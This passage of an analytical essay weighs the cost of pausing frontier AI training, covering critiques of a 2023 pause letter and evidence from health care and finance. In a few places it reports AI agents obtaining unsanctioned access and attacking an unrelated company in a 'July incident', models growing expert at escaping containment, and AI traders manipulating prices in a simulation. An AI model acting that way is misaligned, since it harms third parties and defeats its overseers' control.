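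Loss of control requires a particular set of skills, not competence at every job. The agents in the July incident needed to find software flaws, plan, write messages and divide up work, but they didn't need to practise law or design a bathroom. A model that still fails most freelance projects may therefore already have many of the skills that matter, so those failures are only limited reassurance.

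A narrow skill can produce broad competence only through automated research. A system that could only improve AI models might be unable to write a decent letter, but it could build another system that outperforms people at most things.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the step from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society about as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. A new method has to become a product, and firms have to adopt it and then reorganise their work around it. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. In fields such as medicine, having to prove that a system is safe slows adoption further.

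Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give a system, and engineers know many ways to limit it, from audits and automatic shut-offs to giving a program no more access than its task requires. They would put most of the defence against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They want societies to become more resilient, and they fear that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared.

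The adoption data partly support them. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions and with limited gains so far. Slow reorganisation also helps explain why highly exposed occupations have not collapsed. But Bengio and colleagues found that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Many of them ask only an occasional question, so the figure is better evidence of reach than of dependence.

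The objection is therefore strong for jobs. The biology trial also supports it, because access to a model's knowledge did not readily make novices skilled. The objection is much weaker where harm can precede wide adoption. Hackers can use a model without getting regulatory approval or redesigning a factory. AI companies adopt their own models as soon as they work, sometimes before release, so they can automate research before the rest of the economy adopts the models.

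The July incident tests the other half of the argument, about human control. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people grant power to AI systems, but the agents obtained access that nobody had granted. A defender of their view could answer that this was an ordinary security failure, which better isolation and earlier monitoring would have prevented, and OpenAI is now strengthening both. That answer is reasonable for the models of 2026, but AI models, unlike electric motors, are becoming expert at finding holes in their containment. The disagreement is about whether defences can improve as fast as the models do, and people who doubt it have a reason to want more time.

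### Attention to present harms

The other objection came within days of the letter. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had criticised the race towards ever larger language models. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper as evidence of risk. The four researchers replied on 31 March 2023 that the letter had distracted the public with imaginary powerful minds. In their view, the real harms were already happening: companies exploited workers, took people's data without consent, flooded the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose when content is synthetic, document their training data and answer for what their products do.

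They were right about several things. Pausing the training of stronger models would not have helped people whom existing systems had already treated unfairly. The phrase "human-competitive" also helped advertise products whose makers stood to gain from it. Talk of what AI might decide to do can obscure the role of the people responsible. Even in the Hugging Face incident, where nobody ordered the attack, OpenAI's staff chose the training methods, relaxed the safeguards and missed the early signs.

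Some evidence suggests that attention did move toward frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in their 2025 report but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on those risks. They said other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would assess the broader concerns. The change shows that specialists had to choose what to cover, but one report can't show that the dropped problems received less attention overall.

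The best reply to Bender and her colleagues is that the frontier dangers have become real. In 2023 they could fairly say that the institute was describing machines that didn't exist. By the end of 2026, agents had attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and a developer had rated its own product Critical for cybersecurity. The older harms remain just as serious, and several remedies address both kinds of harm. A company that must document its training, admit outside auditors and pay for the damage it causes has a stronger reason to prevent both discrimination and break-ins. The two camps still compete for attention and scarce regulators, and they disagree about whether to limit capability itself.

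## Counting what delay would cost in health care

Slowing AI development allows more time to build defences, but people may die because medical benefits arrive later. To estimate how many, we have to separate three kinds of benefit. The first is what hospitals and clinics already get from the systems they use now. The second is what they could get from wider use of existing models, which most of them lack or barely use. The third requires models stronger than any available today. A pause on frontier training directly delays only the third kind.

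A pause could affect the other benefits indirectly. Investors might lose interest and build fewer data centres, which would make existing models more expensive to run. Or companies might serve customers with the chips they had reserved for training, which would make existing models cheaper to run. A badly drafted law could also cover the software a hospital uses to read medical images. These effects depend on how the slowdown is designed, but any slowdown that works would cause the loss that comes from getting stronger models later.

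Medicine has yet to use much of the AI capability that already exists. Clinical trials take so long that doctors are reading results for models that AI companies have since replaced several times. A clinic that uses one of those models could switch to a better one without anyone training a new model.

### How much needs stronger models?

Some people who favour slowing down think existing models could supply gains for years. A Semafor journalist made this argument in a commentary on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for a temporary American and Chinese pause in frontier research. Kokotajlo said his group were "not exactly de-growthers". The journalist's own view was that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, given more data centres, even if frontier development stopped today. He offered no estimate for medicine.

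Amodei expects far more from future models. His belief that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years goes back to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he guessed that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. Medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, including the elimination of most cancer. He was very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and many depend on the results of earlier ones.

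These two positions are compatible, because today's models could bring years of improvement and stronger ones could bring ten times as much. Amodei trained as a biologist and went into AI because he thought it would speed up medical research. He favours slowing down himself, though he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay.

Nobody can measure what models that don't exist yet would do for patients, but trials of existing systems can show what has limited the benefits so far. If it is the model's ability, stronger models should help a great deal. Patients lose less by waiting for a stronger model if the limit is how people use the model or how long it takes to test a drug.

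### Breast screening with a narrow system

The best evidence that AI can improve care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Its AI system only analyzes mammograms and is unrelated to frontier models. Normally two radiologists examine each woman's images. In the trial, the AI sorted images by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

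That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to test whether AI made screening more than 20% worse, and they ruled that out. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", goes further than the main result supports.

Other results were clearer. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no increase in false alarms. Most of that rise follows from the extra detections, which would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had not changed. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, and the trial did not measure deaths. The saving in radiologists' time is therefore the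 more certain benefit, and it is valuable wherever radiologists are scarce.

These women would have lost nothing if frontier training had halted in 2021. Medical evidence is also slow to gather. The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi, has tested a general-purpose model on real patients. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, run most consultations there on their own. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes.

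Staff of Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). They reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians used the tool. An error in the notes may or may not hurt the patient, though. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later randomised trial of whether patients did better with the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

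The raw figures are slightly worse for the AI group, but they are not evidence of harm, because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. This estimate does not prove a benefit, but it leaves a modest one possible and makes a large one unlikely.

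Even a modest benefit could be worthwhile. If the central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, preventing one failure takes 200 consultations and $8 in model fees, at 4 cents per patient. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which more than covers the model fee but not the cost of running the surrounding software.

The tool did improve the officers' written work. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of their approving the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But the officers often did not act on the tool's advice. Experts also reviewed the advice it gave with 1,000 of its most serious warnings, and rated 92% of it wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts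 thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified.

A better model would do little about that. Suppose officers kept fully following a fifth of the advice, whatever its quality. Raising the share of sound advice from 92% to 99% would then increase the share of warnings that lead to sound, fully followed advice from about 18% to 19%. Getting officers to fully follow twice as much of the current advice would raise it to 36%. In practice, officers might trust a more accurate model more, so improving the advice could also lead them to follow more of it.

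Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says she would normally have sent the child home. Her story doesn't conflict with the trial, because such cases are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. In their trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, against 17 in the other group, a difference that chance could also explain.

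Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more. According to research cited by Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of the deaths in poorer countries that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached care. A tool that improves decisions in ordinary clinics could therefore save many lives, even without new medicines.

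### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

The gap between how well a model performs alone and how much it helps people is clearest in experiments that measure both. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 American doctors and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual sources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

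The doctors had a tool that scored far higher than they did, but it hardly improved their answers. They may have asked it poor questions, or stuck to their first idea and dismissed the model's answers when they differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that the confidence interval, from 4 points worse to 8 points better, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

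Members of the public fared worse in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, for which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

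When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time. Most participants in every group chose the wrong one, and the groups did about equally well.

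Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out where the knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of them, and the misses were often because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers, which is understandable because the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only a third of those conditions were right. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

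Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. People using models that scored above 80% on medical exam questions sometimes scored below 20% themselves on the same topics. Tests with simulated patients, played by another model, were little better at predicting the results because the simulated patients got more from the conversation than people did. A health service that chose a chatbot by its exam score could give patients something less useful than a search engine.

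One of the newest trials had a much better result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did.

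Students know which symptoms matter and how to describe them, but haven't yet learned many rare diseases. Lay people lack the vocabulary, and experienced doctors have firm opinions. That would explain why the students gained most, though the tests also differed in difficulty and nobody has compared the three groups directly. The students also weren't tested with real patients, who forget things and come back a week later.

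Newer models may be better at drawing out missing symptoms than the old ones that the doctors and the public used. The old models already scored 92–95% on diagnosis when working alone, so a stronger model could improve only a little on these cases. There was much more room to improve the advice on what to do next, which the old models often got wrong even when given the full scenario. Stronger models would matter still more if health services wanted AI to see patients without a clinician. Such a system would have to be right almost every time and call for help when needed, which is much harder than scoring well on written cases.

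### Note-taking

Doctors have adopted AI fastest for paperwork. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, citing the American Medical Association, reports that 81% of American physicians used AI at work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. That figure includes scheduling and note-taking, so it doesn't mean that 81% use AI to help with diagnosis.

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or work as usual for two months. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Both groups of scribe users reported less strain and "occasionally" noticed significant inaccuracies. They used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so heavier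 users might save more time.

In a second randomised trial, with 66 clinicians, AI scribes saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day and reduced exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review covering both trials, rates the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low.

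Time savings help patients only if doctors spend the saved time on them. HealthDay (2026) reports that, among 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, those who adopted scribes saw 0.49 more patients a week than those who did not, or about one more every two weeks. The clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this small effect. One of the researchers, Rebecca Mishuris, said in a statement from Mass General Brigham that the time savings were unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. Scribes may simply make the work more pleasant, which is valuable in a profession that many people leave but will not save many lives.

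### Drugs

Stronger models could matter most in drug discovery, because a new drug adds to what medicine knows, while a chatbot can only pass that knowledge on. The record so far is promising but short. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs is a vendor in this field, so it has little reason to understate the successes.

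Whether that changes soon depends partly on what counts as an AI drug. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, as designed with AI. IntuitionLabs lists a different drug as the furthest along, so it evidently uses a stricter definition. Zasocitinib is clearly effective. In two large trials, 61% and 52% of patients improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 4–5% on placebo and about 16% on an older pill, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In the trial against Sotyktu, a rival with the same target, patients on zasocitinib were more than 2.5 times as likely to have completely clear skin. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

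IntuitionLabs itself suggests that the leader is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design a molecule against it. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

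The human trials have been slower. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a Chinese trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after the 12 weeks than before, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Each group had only about 18 patients, and a gain over 12 weeks doesn't show that people live longer. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that Insilico registered its large confirmatory trial in July 2026, and that DSP-1181, an earlier AI-designed molecule, was dropped by its developers in 2022.

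Trial results suggest that AI helps most in finding drugs that pass early safety tests. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. In Phase 1, which checks safety in a small group of people, 80–90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, the same as for other drugs. At those rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered molecules entering trials would reach the large Phase 3 trials, instead of 20. IQVIA (2026), which tracks drug development, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-assisted programmes at small companies in the latest three-year period.

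AI has apparently become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. It has not yet been shown to improve the choice of targets, and a drug that hits the wrong protein fails in Phase 2 however well it is designed. A stronger model might capture how disease works well enough to identify better targets. If that raised the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 60%, 50% more drugs would pass that phase. But the missing knowledge may depend on experiments nobody has run, in which case a stronger model alone would not be enough.

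IQVIA also found that the average total development time rose back to its highest level of the past decade. Faster drug design has not yet shortened the whole process, and it does not shorten the time a trial must spend following patients.

### Turning a year's delay into lives

Arguments against a slowdown often start with the number of people who would die during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year, as part of a model of life expectancy. The naive calculation is to multiply the yearly figure by the length of the delay, so that a one-year pause would kill 62 million people.

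For that to be right, stronger AI would have to prevent every death in the world, starting on the day of its release, and nothing else could prevent any of them. A better estimate is:

lives lost = deaths per year × share preventable × years of delay × pass-through

The share preventable includes only deaths that treatments dependent on stronger models would prevent once those treatments reach everyone who needs them. It excludes deaths that existing drugs or today's models could prevent. Pass-through is the fraction of the delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatment.

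If the share is 5%, the new treatments would prevent 3.1 million deaths a year at full use, but they would take years to reach patients. Under the table's assumptions, the first patients get them 5, 10 or 15 years after the stronger model appears, to allow for research, trials and approval, and use then spreads evenly over another ten years. The table gives the lives lost to a one-year delay with full pass-through, counted over the 20 years after the model would otherwise have arrived.

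| Share of deaths preventable | First patients after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 0.3 million |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 20% | 12.4 million | 11.8 million | 5.6 million |
| 50% | 31 million | 29 million | 14 million |

All of these figures are far below 62 million, but most are still enormous. They depend most on the share of deaths that could be prevented, which nobody knows. No trial of generative AI has yet shown a reduction in deaths, so even 1% is a guess about future models.

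Long trials and slow adoption reduce the loss of life from a delay less than people tend to assume. A one-year delay moves the whole stream of benefits a year later, so within 20 years the world loses the benefit it would have had in the twentieth year. A longer wait for treatment postpones this loss but does not remove it. If the count covered 30 years, every column would show the same numbers. If it covered only ten, a 5% share would mean 1.4 million lives lost if the first patients got the treatments after five years, and none if they had to wait ten or more. A government that looks only a decade ahead could therefore expect no loss of life from a delay that eventually leads to millions of deaths.

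The total can be permanently lower if only part of a delay in AI passes through to patients. Suppose promising drugs already wait two years for trials because hospitals lack the staff and patients to run them. A drug that AI designs a year later joins the same queue and may still reach patients on the same date. Conventional research, helped by today's models, would also find some of the treatments in the meantime. A one-year pause may also delay a given capability by less than a year if chips and methods keep improving. If half of the delay passed through, the 3.1 million would fall to about 1.6 million.

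The expected loss of life from delay can be large even when the share of deaths that stronger AI would prevent is deeply uncertain. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a future like Amodei's, in which stronger AI eventually prevents half of all deaths, and a 90% chance to one in which it prevents 1%. The expected share is 5.9%, so a year's delay in AI would lead to an expected 3.7 million additional deaths if it delays these benefits by a full year. About 85% of those deaths come from the scenario this person thinks unlikely. The expected loss is small only for someone who is very confident that such a future won't happen.

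A count of deaths also treats a child with malaria and a 95-year-old with heart failure alike. Treatment postpones death rather than preventing it, so years of life are a fairer measure. If the 3.1 million people each gained ten years, the delay would take away 31 million years of life, but if they gained six months, it would take away only about 1.6 million. The death count also understates the harm of delay by leaving out suffering. A pill that clears psoriasis in a third of patients would add nothing to the table, but a year's delay would give those patients another year of symptoms. A delayed cure also comes too late for some patients. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

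In this model, cutting a year from the time treatments spend in trials, approval and adoption would exactly offset a one-year pause. Governments could also make that cut without a pause and save still more lives, so the pause would still do harm. But limited trial capacity and slow adoption delay existing treatments as well as future ones, and governments can work on both problems while frontier training is paused.

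## Counting what delay would cost in finance

Banks can adopt a better AI model much faster than hospitals, because hospitals have to follow patients for years to find out whether it works. Banks would therefore lose out sooner if stronger models were delayed. As in medicine, though, firms could still use their existing models, and use them more widely, during a halt to frontier training.

Generative AI in finance works mainly on text, figures and code. Analysts use it to extract numbers from company reports and draft investment memos. Insurers use it to summarise claims, compliance officers to check documents against regulations, and call-centre staff to look up answers during calls. Programmers use it to write and test the software that supports this work.

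Long before ChatGPT, banks trained older kinds of machine learning on past transactions to spot card fraud and predict who would repay a loan. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. This is the agency's own account, but it shows that "AI" can save large sums in finance without a frontier model, and a pause would not delay those savings.

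Generative AI can also help with fraud, for instance by reading the messages around a suspicious payment. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports an estimate from Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, that financial crime costs the UK about £15 billion a year. If stronger models eventually prevented another tenth of that, a year's delay would cost about £1.5 billion. The true loss would probably be smaller, because criminals would also have to wait for stronger models.

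### Measured gains and company claims

*The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee et al., 2024) reports one of the few controlled tests inside a bank. Engineers at ANZ, in Australia, did the same Python exercises with or without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and those with Copilot took about 42% less time. However, the researchers were testing a tool their own employer had bought, and short exercises are easier than changing a bank's old software. Even if the full gain carried over, an engineer who spends a third of the week writing code would save about 14% of the week.

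The best evidence on customer service comes from a software company whose support work resembles a bank's. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Beginners gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant ran on a model older than GPT-4, so firms could have had this gain without any of the frontier training since 2023.

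Suppliers' figures are much harder to turn into savings. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covers 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113. The benchmark also gives partial credit for unfinished work, so a bank would still have to find out how long its staff spend finishing it.

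Surveys measure adoption better than benefit. The Bank of England and the FCA published the latest British survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed use AI, up from 75% in 2024, and that generative AI makes up 56% of their AI systems. A different set of firms answered in 2024, so the rise is approximate. Firms rated efficiency and productivity as the main benefits, but these ratings are opinions. Use is also concentrated, with the ten largest users running 43% of all the systems.

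Only 105 firms completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, but just 2%, about two firms, gave them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and found that 30% used agents, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The two regulators surveyed different kinds of firm, so the gap between 80% and 30% is weak evidence of a difference between the two cities. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, based on a survey carried out with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements, found that 81% of firms worldwide are adopting AI.

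### Can a model do an analyst's work?

Many of these uses depend on finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and documents and calculating with them. Artificial Analysis built a test of this skill, described in *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), with 80 questions from 14 fields, including financial models as well as government spending and river data. A model attempts each question five times and passes only if all five answers are right. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 54% of the questions. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had passed 62.5%, or 50 of the 80, a result OpenAI also reports.

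That improvement took about three months, and it is an example of what delaying stronger models would postpone. An employer might still not notice the improvement, because Astra gave at least one wrong answer to 30 of the 80 questions. Without knowing in advance which 30, someone has to check every answer.

Running Astra several times wouldn't identify them reliably. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* page, no model is right on more than 71.3% of single attempts. Astra's 50 dependable questions account for 62.5 points of its average, so it is right less than a quarter of the time on the other 30. A majority vote among its answers to those 30 would often be wrong. In the ten models that Artificial Analysis examined, the most common fault was committing early to a wrong source or interpretation and then defending it, which happened in 57% of failed attempts.

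The test has no human scores, so it can't show whether Astra is human-competitive at analysis. It also leaves out most of what senior analysts are paid for. On Finance Agent v2, a benchmark closer to investment work, the best score in August was 81.8% on general quantitative analysis but only 34.5% on financial modelling, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. Stronger models could therefore be worth a good deal to investment banks, though less to an insurer that mainly wants summaries of claims.

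### Risks that come with adoption

The same survey of British firms shows how much finance depends on a few suppliers. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Three providers account for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing suppliers, and three companies account for 54% of those with model suppliers. The supplier shares are based on the number of relationships, not on money or transactions. But many firms called their cloud supplier critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving it.

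Firms also understand the systems they buy less well than the ones they build. For systems they build, 77% rely on deep technical knowledge, compared with 24% for systems they buy, where most depend on the supplier's assurances instead. A faulty update could therefore affect many banks at once, and few could diagnose it.

Funds that consult the same or similar models may also make the same trades, such as all selling in a falling market. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds did so less than once a year. A few of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the panic of March 2020. However, frequent trading does not prove that funds trade alike, and these funds used older methods than today's language models.

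凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI traders in a Wharton School simulation came to manipulate prices without communicating, by responding to one another's moves. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, and that fewer than a tenth of surveyed British firms expect AI agents to execute trades within a year. For now, the more likely danger is that people at different firms follow similar AI advice.

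The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, tightened its guidance on AI agents in October. Its June draft had advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board dropped that advice because agents don't reason like people and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. The board now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. It also lists some risks of not using AI, including being less able to detect cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

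Regulators worry most about cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board and heads the Bank of England, warned finance ministers about them in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*) and asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, reports that AI agents and downloadable models have become more sophisticated since July.

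A pause in frontier training would not reduce a bank's dependence on its cloud supplier, and would do little about models giving similar advice, because both come from models already in use. A pause could slow the growth of attackers' abilities and give banks time to repair old software, but it would also postpone better defensive tools. In Hong Kong, 90% of surveyed firms already use or are evaluating frontier models for cyber defence.

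### Three cases from late 2026

Recent events have made these warnings seem more urgent, but AI's part in them is easy to exaggerate.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses. So nobody has shown that a bank's encryption has failed.

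The discovery does raise doubts about the timetable for replacing that encryption. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that British guidance asks banks to move their high-priority systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035. Those dates rest on the assumption that the main threat is a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Nine days before the joint statement, the Bank of England had told the most important firms to aim to beat the deadlines.

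The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is weaker evidence about frontier AI. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the danger came from how much access Binance had given its own software, so a pause on training would not have removed it.

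In mid-November, outages hit JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft 365, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that neither the government nor the companies had evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected. The US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. JPMorgan's outage has no such explanation, so it shouldn't count as harm from AI. Hurried patching is still a hazard for banks, since a poorly tested patch can stop payments just as an attack can.

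### From a bank's savings to the whole economy

The gains in finance are a small part of what AI might add to the economy, and economists disagree widely about the total. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the 2023 letter, gave one of the lowest figures in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He thought even that was too high, because the early studies he used covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

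Goldman Sachs expected about ten times as much. In 2023 its economists estimated that generative AI could raise yearly world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Their estimate was higher mainly because they assumed that AI would affect far more tasks and that many displaced workers would find new productive work, though banks that finance technology companies also have some interest in such forecasts.

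Neither estimate allows for AI that does most research itself. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks AI that could outperform people at most cognitive tasks could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined whether such systems could raise growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. They found this plausible, because AI workers can be copied and can help build more of themselves, but they didn't think high confidence was warranted. Construction, energy, regulation or tasks that still need people could hold growth back.

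We can turn these estimates into the cost of a year's delay. Take a world economy of $100 trillion a year, somewhat below the real figure, and ignore other growth for the two lower estimates. Suppose the gain arrives in ten equal yearly steps and then lasts. A one-year delay costs one step in each of ten years and nothing afterwards, so the total loss equals the full gain for a single year:

lost output = yearly output × eventual gain × years of delay

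| Estimate | Eventual gain | Lost to a one-year delay | If a quarter of the gain needs stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | $0.66 trillion | $0.17 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | $7 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Explosive growth | 30% growth a year instead of 3% | $27 trillion in the first year, and more each year after | Not applicable: all of it does |

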